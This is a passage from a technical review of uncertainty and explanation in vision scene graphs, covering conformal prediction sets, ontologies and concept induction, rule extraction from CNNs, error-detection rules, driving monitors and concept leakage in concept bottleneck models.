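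First, they set aside 7,174 images for calibration and matched detected pairs of objects to annotated pairs when both boxes had an overlap of at least 0.5. For each matched object, they computed one minus the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so a high value means the network gave that label a low probability. They did the same for predicates.

Next, the method sets a cut-off for each class. Suppose the calibration images contain 99 matched bicycles. The method sorts their 99 values and takes the 95th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If that value is 0.88, the cut-off is 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. An object's label set then includes "bicycle" whenever the network gives that label a probability of at least 12%. In the street image, the doubtful vehicle would probably get the set {bicycle, motorcycle}.

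The method then forms every possible triplet from the subject, predicate and object sets. An edge with two possible subjects, three predicates and two objects has 12 possible triplets.

The theory guarantees the chosen coverage for each class if the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same source and their order doesn't matter. The 95% rule also needs at least 19 examples of a class to set a useful cut-off, and Nag and colleagues only ensured that each class had at least two.

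The results for four of the methods fell short of the targets:

| Method | Objects covered | Predicates covered | Triplets covered | Average triplets per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | |
| Motifs | 88.9% | 84.1% | 75.0% | 866 |
| VCTree | 89.4% | 88.6% | 80.1% | 819 |
| SQUAT | 90.3% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 817 |
| BGNN | 90.4% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 972 |

Nag and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the models' high uncertainty and to possible differences between the training and test images. The second explanation is more convincing, because uncertainty alone should make the sets larger without reducing their coverage.

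The target for triplets is also too high. Nag and colleagues calculated it as 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, arguing that the guarantee for the subject is contained in the guarantee for the object. But the subject and object are different things in the image, and either can be wrong. If the errors are independent, the target should be 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 81.2%, and in the worst case it is 80%. Nag and colleagues take it as support for their theorem that the measured triplet coverage is close to the product of the object and predicate coverage. A likelier reason for the match is that errors in the subject and the object often occur together.

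The sets contain four or five labels per object on average, 14 to 17 of the 50 possible predicates, and hundreds of triplets for each pair of objects. To shorten them, Nag and colleagues used BLIP-2, a vision-language model, to remove implausible triplets such as "hand covered in boat". They gave it the relevant part of the image and five candidate statements at a time. This roughly halved the triplet sets, to between 389 and 464 triplets, and reduced coverage by at most 0.3 points. The sets are still too long for anyone to read, but their size shows how many alternatives a graph leaves out when it gives a single confident-looking triplet for an edge.

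Coverage also excludes missed objects, because the calculation uses only matched detections. With the filtered sets, Motifs recovered 38.5% of all annotated triplets within its top 50 predictions, up from 23.6% with single triplets. The improvement is partly automatic, since each prediction now contains hundreds of candidate triplets.

### Graphs that keep several possibilities

Some robotics systems keep a distribution over labels on each node and update it as the robot moves. *PSG-Nav* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph for robots that search homes for a named object. Each time the robot sees an object, the detector's top label gets one vote. After seven votes for "table" and three for "desk", the node assigns 0.7 to "table" and 0.3 to "desk". *PSG-Nav* uses votes instead of confidence scores because open-vocabulary detectors are often poorly calibrated.

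The shares are not calibrated probabilities either. If the detector mistakes a sofa for a bed from every angle, "bed" will get all the votes.

The system multiplies the shares to get the probability of a combination. If one object has a share of 0.7 for "table" and a neighbouring object has 0.8 for "chair", "table and chair" gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. For a whole home, even the most likely combination often has a probability below 10%. The system therefore groups nearby objects, and a language model removes combinations that make little sense, such as a toilet in a living room. The system then samples three possible versions of the home, and the language model compares places to search in each.

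In simulated homes from the HM3D collection, the robot found its target in 66.1% of searches, compared with 58.4% when each object had one fixed label. On two other collections, the rates were 44.8% compared with 42.5%, and 67.9% compared with 58.5%. When the system kept the distributions but didn't group the objects, its HM3D rate was only 58.8%, so the gain depended on how it used the probabilities. When it sampled one version of the home instead of three, the rate was 63.3%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the repeated comparisons by a language model may be slow in large buildings.

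In *SCOUT*, a system by Mao, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026), the robot also uses uncertainty to decide where to look next. For each view of an object, it multiplies the previous probability of every label by the new one and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This can quickly push a label's probability too high. If each view gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first label reaches 0.98 after ten views, even if all ten contain the same misleading evidence. The planner reduces this risk by favouring new viewing angles.

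Mao and colleagues compared their robot with one that followed a fixed route through two simulated scenes, with three trials per method and scene. In the harder scene, which had rotated and partly hidden objects, their robot correctly identified 94% of objects and 39% of relations, compared with 74% and 27% for the fixed route. It did not reach its target level of certainty in this scene within 50 views. In one trial, it mistook two views of the same shelf for two shelves, which added a duplicate shelf and many false "on" relations to the graph. A distribution over labels can't represent this error, and the edges have no probabilities of their own.

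A distribution over whole graphs could represent it, with one possible graph containing one shelf and another containing two. Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, define this as

P(S, θ | Z) = π(S | Z) × B(θ | S, Z)

where Z stands for the sensor measurements, S for the objects, labels and relations, and θ for positions and shapes. The first factor is the probability of a particular set of objects and relations, and the second is the probability of their geometry given that set.

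Their system implements only the second factor. Each object has a distribution over its position and extent that narrows as measurements accumulate, so it stays wide for an object seen briefly from far away. Labels and structure are fixed. When the system compares a new view with its map, it only matches objects that have the same label, so a chair that the first stage mislabels as a stool can't match the chair already there. Ali and colleagues report the best object accuracy to date across six indoor and outdoor datasets, which supports keeping uncertainty about geometry but doesn't test uncertainty about labels.

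This extra information makes graphs harder to read. With 16 objects and two plausible labels for each, there are 65,536 combinations of labels, even before counting uncertainty about relations. Listing the two most likely labels on each node keeps the graph readable but doesn't show which labels belong together. PSG-Nav converts its distributions into a few ordinary graphs before passing them to the language model, and people would probably need something similar.

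### Calibrated for the wrong reasons

Isotonic regression greatly improved the calibration of YOLOv8-L without changing the network. The detector still recognises bicycles the same way, whether by their wheels or by the cycle lane beneath them. Both ways could produce well-calibrated scores on ordinary street photographs. The difference might only appear with a bicycle in a living room, where a detector that relied on cycle lanes could give a misleading score.

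A relation's score can be calibrated even if it doesn't depend on the image. In the invented frequency table from earlier, 60% of the annotated relations between a person and a bicycle were "riding". If new photographs have the same mix, a program that gives "riding" a score of 0.60 for every such pair is perfectly calibrated for that predicate.

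## Ontologies and logical rules as explanations

A graph contains only the objects and relations that some model put there, even if its scores are well calibrated. A program can use the axioms of an ontology to derive further facts in steps that people can check. But depending on how the program treats missing facts, it can also derive a false statement about the street from something the detector missed.

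### What an ontology adds

An ontology-based description of a scene has two parts, for which Liartis, Dervakos and colleagues, in *Semantic Queries Explaining Opaque Machine Learning Classifiers*, use the standard names. The TBox holds the axioms about classes and relations, and the ABox holds facts about individual things. For the street image, the ABox might state that object 1 is a car and object 2 is a bicycle. The TBox might contain three axioms:

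- Every car and every bicycle is a vehicle.
- Nothing is both a vehicle and a person.
- Every bicycle in motion has a person riding it.

The first axiom creates a class hierarchy, so a search for vehicles finds both objects. The second is a constraint. If another detector labels object 2 a person, the program can prove that at least one of the labels is wrong, though not which one.

The third axiom lets the program infer the presence of an object that no detector reported. If a tracking system detects that the bicycle is moving, the program infers that someone is riding it, even though the graph has no node for a person. This inference is only as reliable as the axiom, which fails for a bicycle on the roof rack of a moving car.

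### When "not detected" becomes "not present"

Suppose the 0.5 threshold has again removed the person, leaving a car and a bicycle in the ABox, and someone asks whether there is a person in the street.

Databases and many rule languages make the closed-world assumption, under which a statement counts as false if the program cannot derive it. If the program cannot derive that a person is present, it infers that no person is present. A rule such as "if no person is present, the vehicle may pass close to the bicycle" would then apply even to a bicycle with a rider.

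OWL, the standard ontology language for the web, instead makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that the program can neither prove nor disprove is unknown. Liartis and colleagues formalize this for queries by defining a certain answer as one that holds in every model of the knowledge base, meaning every situation that fits its facts and axioms. A street with a car and a parked bicycle fits the ABox, and so does a street with a car, a bicycle and a rider. Neither "there is a person" nor "there is no person" holds in both, so neither follows.

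Deriving that nobody is there would require an axiom that the car and the bicycle are the only objects in the scene, which amounts to claiming that the detector missed nothing.

The closed-world reading is correct for the detector's output, because the output file lists everything the detector returned, but it is risky when a program applies it to the scene. An ontology can distinguish the output from the scene with classes such as "detected person" and "person", and apply the closed-world assumption only to the first. Neither reading uses the score of 0.46, which the threshold has already discarded.

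### Concept induction

Ontologies can also describe what activates a single neuron inside a network. Concept induction is a method for finding such descriptions. It takes a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and background knowledge K, and looks for a class expression E such that

K ⊨ E(p) for every p in P, and K ⊭ E(q) for every q in N

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". For a neuron, P contains images that activate it strongly and N contains images that activate it weakly or not at all.

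Take three invented positive images and three negative ones, with these annotated objects:

| Positive images | Negative images |
|---|---|
| road, car, crosswalk | road, car |
| road, bicycle, crosswalk | road, tree |
| road, person, crosswalk | sofa, lamp |

The expression "contains a road" holds for all three positive images but also for two negative ones. "Contains a crosswalk" separates the two sets perfectly. The class hierarchy also allows more general answers. If the positive images had contained a car, a bus and a bicycle, and the negative images no vehicles, the program could have found "contains a vehicle" even though no annotator had used that word.

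The condition for N requires only that K does not entail E(q), which is weaker than requiring K to entail that E(q) is false. An image whose crosswalk the annotators did not label therefore counts as an image without a crosswalk.

When no expression separates the sets perfectly, the program ranks approximate ones. One measure is coverage, the share of all examples that the expression classifies correctly. In the example, "contains a road" has a coverage of 4/6, or about 0.67.

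### Labelling neurons with two million classes

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University applied this method to a network that sorts photographs into ten types of scene, such as kitchens and streets. The first version, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023), examined the 64 neurons of a layer near the output. It used a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia as background knowledge, and linked each of 1,370 images to this hierarchy through the names of the objects annotated in the image. The network never received these names.

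For each neuron, P contained the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation, and N contained those that produced at most 20%. Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90, so the cut-offs were 8.72 and 2.18. The best expression was "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994, although some of the images in P showed no crosswalk.

The researchers treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new photographs. They searched Google Images for the label, gave most of the results to the network, and confirmed the label if at least 80% of them activated the neuron. They also measured how often images found with other labels activated it. These are some of the results:

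| Label | Coverage | Images found with this label that activated the neuron | Other images that activated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| skyscraper | 0.992 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% |
| plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% |

The test confirmed labels for 20 neurons. On the remaining photographs, 19 of the 20 showed statistically significantly higher activation for images matching their label than for other images. The exception was the neuron labeled "building".

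Coverage barely predicted which labels would pass, as the last two rows show, so the test on new images was essential. One likely reason for the poor prediction is that coverage also counts correctly classified negative images, and N can be much larger than P. With 10 positive and 990 negative images, an expression that holds for no image has a coverage of 0.99.

The test may also have been easier to pass than it appears. According to the 2023 paper, an image counted as activating a neuron only if it produced at least 80% of the maximum activation. But for neuron 1, the paper reports that 91% of the crosswalk images in the final test reached 8.72 and that their median activation was 4.13. These figures can't both be true. The reported percentages and medians are consistent if the researchers counted any activation above zero. A confirmed label would then mean that most images of the object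 activate the neuron at least slightly.

Many images without the labeled object also activate the neuron, so activation is less reliable evidence of the object than one would expect from the label. If one photograph in ten contained a crosswalk, and the rates for neuron 1 held, only about 25% of the photographs that activated the neuron would contain one (0.1 × 0.887 / (0.1 × 0.887 + 0.9 × 0.289)).

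In *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) later compared the group's concept induction labels with those from two neural methods. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to 20,000 common English words through a vision-language model, and GPT-4 received lists of the objects in positive and negative images. Concept induction produced 19 distinct labels that passed both tests, GPT-4 produced 12, and CLIP-Dissect produced 5. However, GPT-4's passing labels covered 25 neurons, compared with 19 for concept induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect, because GPT-4 gave several neurons the same label.

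The researchers prefer concept induction partly because people can follow how it arrives at a label, whereas GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect are opaque. This makes mistakes in the labelling easier to find, but it doesn't make the neuron any more transparent, because the derivation uses only the annotations and the split between P and N.

### Objects or visual properties

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi criticised this earlier work, which one of them had led, in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (November 2026). Labels such as "cross_walk" name objects that tend to be in the picture when a neuron is active, but they don't show which visual properties drive the neuron. A neuron with that label might respond to any parallel stripes. The earlier studies had also examined only one layer.

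The new study used networks that classify crops, weeds and flowers. In an earlier experiment, such networks received only 20-by-20-pixel patches of each photograph, and most patches showed little or none of the plant. On one dataset with two classes, the networks still classified about 91% of the patches correctly, so they had learned to use the background.

To find out what the neurons respond to in these patches, the researchers replaced object names with measurements of texture, edges and shapes. They divided the range of each measurement into intervals and made each interval a class in an OWL ontology. A label might be "the third Gabor value is between 0.105 and 0.150", where Gabor filters measure stripes and textures of different widths and directions. Their induction program used a closed-world reasoner. The closed-world assumption is less of a problem here than with objects, because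 the researchers measured every property of every patch, so a value outside one interval must be in another.

They learned the expressions on 70% of the patches and tested them on the rest. An expression passed if the neuron was significantly more active on patches that matched it, by at least a moderate amount. They started with 105,000 pairs of a neuron and a family of measurements, but many produced no usable expression or too few matching patches. Of the 48,013 pairs they could test, 13,164 (27.4%) passed.

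The share that passed was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in later ones and 12.0% in the deepest. Edge measurements had the highest rate, at 64.5%, followed by Gabor filters at 60.9%. The differences between layers and between measurement types are hard to separate, because a language model chose which measurements to test in each layer and assigned edges and Gabor filters only to the middle ones.

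The labels also didn't show which networks depended most on the background. The share of tested pairs that passed was 29.0% on the dataset with 91% accuracy from patches and 28.0% on a flower dataset where patches gave almost no useful information. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the two measures capture different aspects of a network, and note that associations of this kind don't establish what causes its decisions.

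The new labels are more exact than object names but harder to understand, because most people can picture a crosswalk but not a Gabor value of 0.12.

### Turning a network into rules

Rule extraction goes further than labelling by replacing part of a network with a logic program. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020) did this in *ERIC* for convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to detect patterns. They used VGG16, which has 512 filters in its last convolutional layer.

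ERIC first makes each filter binary. It adds up the filter's activations over the whole image and counts the filter as true if the total exceeds its average over the training images. It then trains decision trees to predict the network's output from these true and false values, and turns each path through a tree into a rule. Finally, a person looks at the ten training images that activate each filter most strongly and gives the filter a name. One rule became

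Crowd ∧ ¬Grass → street

which means that an image with a crowd and no grass shows a street.

Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on sets of three types of road scene. The best programs had between 25 and 36 rules, and their accuracy on the validation images was about 10 points lower than the network's on average. The loss varied widely, as these results on the test images show:

| Classes | Network accuracy | Program accuracy | Rules | Possible fidelity |
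|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert road, forest road, street | 94.7% | 90.3% | 25 | 85.0% to 95.6% |
| Desert road, forest road, highway | 81.5% | 81.4% | 36 | 62.9% to 99.9% |
| Forest road, highway, street | 87.1% | 71.6% | 34 | 58.7% to 84.5% |
| Driveway, forest road, street | 90.9% | 69.6% | 33 | 60.5% to 78.7% |

Townsend and colleagues plotted fidelity only as an average over many settings, so the last column gives the range that follows from the two accuracies. The lower limit follows because the program and the network must agree wherever both are right. The upper limit follows because the share of images on which they disagree must be at least the difference between their accuracies. In the second row, the accuracies are almost equal, but the program and the network could still disagree on more than a third of the images if they made different mistakes.

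Longer rules improved accuracy and fidelity but made the program harder to read. When the researchers extracted rules that linked several layers, accuracy fell with each added layer and the program grew exponentially.

NeSyFOLD, a later system, also makes the outputs of the filters in the last convolutional layer binary. It learns default rules with exceptions, such as "a street unless there is grass". It names the filters automatically, using images in which every pixel has an object label, but the names still depend on which objects have labels.

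### What a filter's name leaves out

ERIC names a filter after its top ten images but treats it as true for every image that activates the filter more than average. The top ten may all show crowds while the hundreds of other above-average images show something else. "Crowd" in the rule then doesn't mean what a reader would expect. Other systems that reason with concepts also have this problem of symbols with unintended meanings.

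Negated filters are even less clear. "¬Grass" means that one filter's activation was at or below its average, so the image may still contain grass. One test image showed a forest road with too few trees to activate the filters that the researchers had named after trees. A rule for "grass and no trees" therefore classified the image as a desert road. The network made the same mistake, so the rule matched its output, but the reason "no trees" was false.

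Some filters had no obvious name. The researchers called one "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. They called another "TreesMisc" because it responded to forest scenes with something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood. The likely cause is that networks often represent more features than they have neurons, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for studying networks from the inside.

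Sawant and Krejčí also point out that finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. The decision trees in ERIC select filters that predict the output well, but a filter can predict "street" without contributing much to the network's decision. To test whether it contributes, researchers would have to intervene on the filter, as they do when tracing circuits inside a network.

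Townsend and colleagues reasonably defend rules that sound strange. A network trained only on images of deserts, forests and streets could classify well by inferring a street from people and a lack of grass, even though no person would reason that way. An extracted rule can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody expected.

### Queries that imitate a classifier

Liartis and colleagues explain a classifier without examining its internals. They search for a query over a knowledge base, such as "images that contain a large cube and a large cylinder", that returns the same images the classifier puts in a class. The knowledge base describes the images independently of the classifier, so the query's terms have their ordinary meanings.

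An exact explanation is a query that returns exactly the images the classifier assigns to a class. When no such query exists, two approximations are useful. An under-explanation returns only images from the class but may miss some, and an over-explanation returns all of them but may include others. Suppose a classifier marks 10 images as dangerous, and the query "contains a person and a bicycle" returns 8 images, 6 of which are among the 10. The query's precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.60. Its degree is the number of shared images divided by the number that appear in either set, or 6/12 = 0.50.

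The search begins with one query for each image in the class, listing everything the knowledge base contains about that image. The program then repeatedly replaces the two most similar queries with the most specific query that covers both. If one image contains a large grey cube and the other a large red cube, the combined query matches any image that contains a large cube. The program also removes redundant parts of queries and rejects queries above a set length.

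Liartis and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR-Hans3, a collection of computer-generated images with misleading correlations deliberately built into the training set. One class consists of images with a large cube and a large cylinder, but the large cube is grey in every training image, so a network can learn to rely on its colour. In the test images, which the explanations describe, the large cubes have various colours. If the best query for this class specifies a grey cube, the network has probably learned to rely on the colour.

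The choice of images makes this possible. If every large cube in the test images had also been grey, the queries "large cube" and "large grey cube" would have returned the same images, and it would have been impossible to tell which one matched the network's reasons. Even a query with a degree of 1 is only known to match on the images tested. Other methods address this by editing the scene and checking whether the decision changes.

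These queries also contain no negation, so they can express that an image contains a bicycle but not that it contains no person. A classifier that relied on an absence would have an exact explanation of this kind only if that absence always coincided with the presence of something else.

### Rules that detect errors

Rules can also work on a model's output and flag answers that are probably wrong. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, describe error-detection rules of the form

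error(x) ← predicted class(x) ∧ condition(x)

In their example, a model labels cars by make and country. If it labels a car both "Toyota" and "US", a rule marks "Toyota" as an error. People propose possible conditions for such rules, and a program learns from data which conditions indicate errors for which classes.

Suppose the model labels 100 cars "Toyota" and is right about 80 of them. A condition holds for 20 of the 100, and 12 of those 20 are wrong. Removing the 20 labels leaves 80, of which 72 are right, so precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Shakarian and colleagues prove that the change is always

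K × (error rate under the condition − overall error rate)

where K is the number of predictions that meet the condition divided by the number that don't. Here it is 20/80 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10. Precision therefore improves whenever the model is wrong more often under the condition than it usually is. The condition doesn't need to have anything to do with the cause of the error.

Recall cannot rise, because the rule only removes labels. In the example, the rule also deletes 8 correct labels. If there were 100 Toyotas in total, recall would fall from 0.80 to 0.72.

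A second type of rule replaces the label, which is harder. Suppose 8 of the 20 cars really are Toyotas, 7 are Dodges and 5 are other makes. "Toyota" is probably wrong for each car, but still the most likely single answer. Changing all 20 labels to "Dodge" would make 7 of them correct instead of 8. The rule can thus detect that a label is probably wrong without containing enough information to correct it.

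### Several detectors that disagree

Using several detectors is one way to recover the lost recall. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines six, each trained on simulated aerial images with a different kind of weather. The method uses abduction, the search for a hypothesis that fits the observations. Here, the hypothesis specifies which detectors to trust for which classes.

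Suppose the detector trained on fog labels an object "vehicle" and the one trained on snow labels it "construction". An ontology-style constraint forbids giving one object both labels. If an error rule flags "construction", the conflict disappears. Otherwise, the program can reject every "construction" label from the snow detector, but this also loses buildings that only that detector found. The program tries to keep as many labels as possible while holding the number of conflicts below a limit. When an object still has several labels, the one with the highest confidence is kept.

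Leiva and colleagues tested this on 15 sets of images with mixed weather and reported an average relative improvement in F1 score of about 13.6% over the best single detector. A follow-up paper, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, used six newer detectors on the same test sets. These are the average F1 scores, with abduction in its exact version:

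| Method | 2025 detectors | 2026 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Majority vote | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Abduction | 0.47 | 0.63 |

Abduction had a large lead over majority voting in the 2025 paper but no lead in the 2026 paper. The 2026 paper tested four kinds of vote, and the comparison here uses the best one, which ignored detectors that had found nothing. The earlier lead may have come partly from comparing abduction with a weaker form of voting, though the detectors also changed between the papers. Abduction still did better than voting under a simulated attack that made three of the six detectors give the same wrong label. With 90% of objects under attack, abduction had an F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the vote.

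In the 2026 tests, the researchers also used the true annotations to remove every detection that matched no real object before combining the detectors. The results therefore show how well the method handles wrong labels on real objects. A deployed system has no such annotations and would also have to handle detections of objects that aren't there.

### Catching an error without explaining it

The two papers' error rules used different conditions. The earlier rules relied on knowledge about scenes, such as that the centre of a pedestrian's box should lie on the street, or that a box should be close to the usual size for its class. The 2026 rules used a learned score that estimated the probability of an error in each detection. A program computed this score by measuring how far the detector's 1,024 numbers for the detection were from typical examples of each class. The rule fired if the probability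 exceeded a threshold.

Replacing the hand-written conditions with the learned score changed the final F1 score by less than 0.002. Leiva and colleagues count this as a success, because the learned score needs no knowledge of a new environment. But a logical rule of the form "this is an error because its error score is high" explains almost nothing to a reader, because the reason for the decision is inside another trained model.

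The two kinds of rules caught different errors despite their nearly identical F1 scores. Combining them did not help noticeably, because the combined rules also removed more correct labels. On average, about 74% of the detections flagged by the learned score were errors, but it found only 19% of all errors, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that a label is correct.

The hand-written rules are easier to understand, but they explain only why a label is implausible, not why the detector produced it. If a rule rejects a pedestrian on a rooftop, the reader learns that pedestrians are rarely found there. The rule would be the same whether the detector mistook a chimney for a person because of its shape, its shadow or the fog.

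### Driving monitors

Rules can also be used to check a vehicle's behaviour against a specification. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) proposes writing such specifications as graphs. An abstract scene graph contains the objects and relations that a situation should have, and conditions on their properties. In one example, a car changing lanes around an obstacle must stay at least 5 m from it and at least 30 m from an oncoming vehicle.

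While the car is driving, a separate system builds a scene graph from the car's sensor data. The monitor searches this graph for a part that has the same structure as the specification and includes the car. If it finds one, it checks the conditions. If an oncoming vehicle is 25 m away, the structure matches but the distance is too short, so the verdict is "false" and the monitor reports a violation.

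Saxena and colleagues present this as a research preview. They give a proof-of-concept algorithm but do not measure how well it detects violations. They note that the matching step may be too slow for use on the road, because its running time can grow very quickly with graph size.

The monitor also makes a closed-world assumption, so if it finds no matching structure, it again returns "false". If the sensor system misses the obstacle, the monitor therefore reports a violation even when the car is keeping the right distance. An empty road would have the same effect, so the monitor must also determine when a specification applies.

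The monitor can also overlook a danger. If the specification only mentions the car, the obstacle and the oncoming vehicle, the verdict is the same whether or not a cyclist is in the other lane. Adding a condition that no cyclist is within 5 m would still leave a silent gap, because a cyclist the detector misses can't trigger a violation. Kim and colleagues describe the same gap in their safety checker.

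## Concept scores and symbols that do not mean what they say

A rule that protects cyclists only works if the symbol "cyclist" stands for cyclists. When a model learns its symbols and its decisions from the same examples, the symbols may not keep their intended meanings. In concept leakage, a concept's score contains information beyond whether the named concept is present. In a reasoning shortcut, the model's decisions are correct and consistent with the rules, but its symbols stand for something other than what they name.

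### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes a prediction in two steps. An encoder network turns the image into one score for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak". A second part, the head, predicts a label, such as a bird's species, from these scores alone. The head is often a single linear layer, so anyone can look up how much each concept counts towards each label. Users can also intervene by correcting a score. If the model scores "black wings" 0.2 for a bird whose wings are black, a user can set the score to 1, and the head recalculates the species.

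Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train such a model. In independent training, the encoder learns from annotated images and the head learns from the annotations themselves. In sequential training, the head learns from the scores of an encoder that has already finished training. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

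λ × (concept loss) + (task loss)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With λ at zero, the model is an ordinary network whose "concepts" have no supervision at all.

Concept scores can be hard (0 or 1), soft (anything between 0 and 1) or logits. Parisini and colleagues use "hard" for models with independent training and binary scores, and "soft" and "logit" for models with joint training.

### A bicycle score that reveals the rider

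Suppose a model with the single concept "bicycle" has to decide whether a car should slow down for a rider. It sees 100 invented street photographs:

| Photographs | Number | "Bicycle" score | Rounded score | Slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | 50 | 0.04 | 0 | no |
| Parked bicycle | 25 | 0.97 | 1 | no |
| Ridden bicycle | 25 | 0.91 | 1 | yes |

The concept is correct in every photograph, but the head makes at least 25 mistakes when the scores are rounded because it cannot distinguish parked bicycles from ridden ones. If it uses the original scores instead, it can learn that a score near 0.91 means "slow down" and make no mistakes.

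Joint training encourages the model to encode the rider in the bicycle score, because this lowers the task loss far more than it raises the concept loss. Scoring a ridden bicycle 0.91 instead of 0.97 raises the usual concept loss for that photograph from 0.03 to 0.09. Without information about the rider, the head can do no better on any photograph with a bicycle than to give both answers a probability of 0.5, which results in a task loss of 0.69.

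The explanation "bicycle, 0.91" leaves out the actual reason for slowing down. Interventions can also go wrong. If a user sees a ridden bicycle and sets the score to 1, the correction is accurate, but the head may now output "do not slow down" because 1 is closer to 0.97 than to 0.91.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

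### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

where cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ the model's score for it, y the final label and H(y) the label's entropy. In the bicycle example, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is a bicycle removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty, while the original score removes all of it. The leakage score is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. For the rounded score it is zero.

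The interconcept leakage score compares two concepts in the same way:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Suppose the model also had a "person" concept with one score for "present" and another for "absent", and the riders were the only people in the photographs. The interconcept score for "bicycle" and "person" would be 0.74 − 0.35 = 0.39.

Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy and then gave each head the true concepts. The last column shows how far the head's accuracy fell below that of a new head trained on true concepts:

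| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (tables of numbers) | soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes (rendered objects) | soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
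| 3dshapes | soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

The last model identifies every concept and label correctly, but its head is nearly useless when given the concepts without the leaked information.

Both leakage scores were higher for the second model in each pair. Across eight datasets, the correlation with the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for concepts-task leakage and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure based on small neural networks. Concepts-task leakage had its weakest correlation, 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, so it is only a rough guide to how a medical model will respond to corrections.

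The experiments also show what causes leakage. Raising λ reduced it, but never to zero, and values above about 10 tended to make the task harder to learn or to increase leakage again. Minimum leakage was higher in logit models than in soft ones, because a logit can carry more information than a yes-or-no concept needs. When λ was low, the two encodings leaked about equally. Removing relevant concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a linear head for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9.

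Some models represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score, which leaves even more room for information other than the concept. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such a model identified bird species about as well after researchers removed up to 90% of the annotated concepts. This means that most of its accuracy can't have depended on the removed concepts.

### A rival measure

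Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the scores add about the label once all the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The researchers estimate leakage with two classifiers, one that predicts the label from the true concepts and one that also receives the concept scores. In the bicycle example, the result is 0.5 bits. On artificial data, the estimate generally fell as they reduced the amount of leaked information. A few estimates were negative, which indicates estimation error because true leakage cannot be negative.

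The two measures can disagree. If the true concepts fully determine the label, H(y | c) is zero, and so is leakage as Makonnen and colleagues define it. This was the case for the datasets in the table above, yet some of the models still failed when given the true concepts. The concepts-task score detects this failure because it treats each concept separately.

The papers also differ on whether hard scores leak information. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, while Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found weak leakage in them. The difference probably comes from how the head is trained. If an encoder misses parked bicycles more often than ridden ones, even a score of 0 or 1 contains some information about whether there is a rider. The head can learn this pattern if it is trained on the encoder's output, but not if it is trained on the annotations.

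### The case for some leakage

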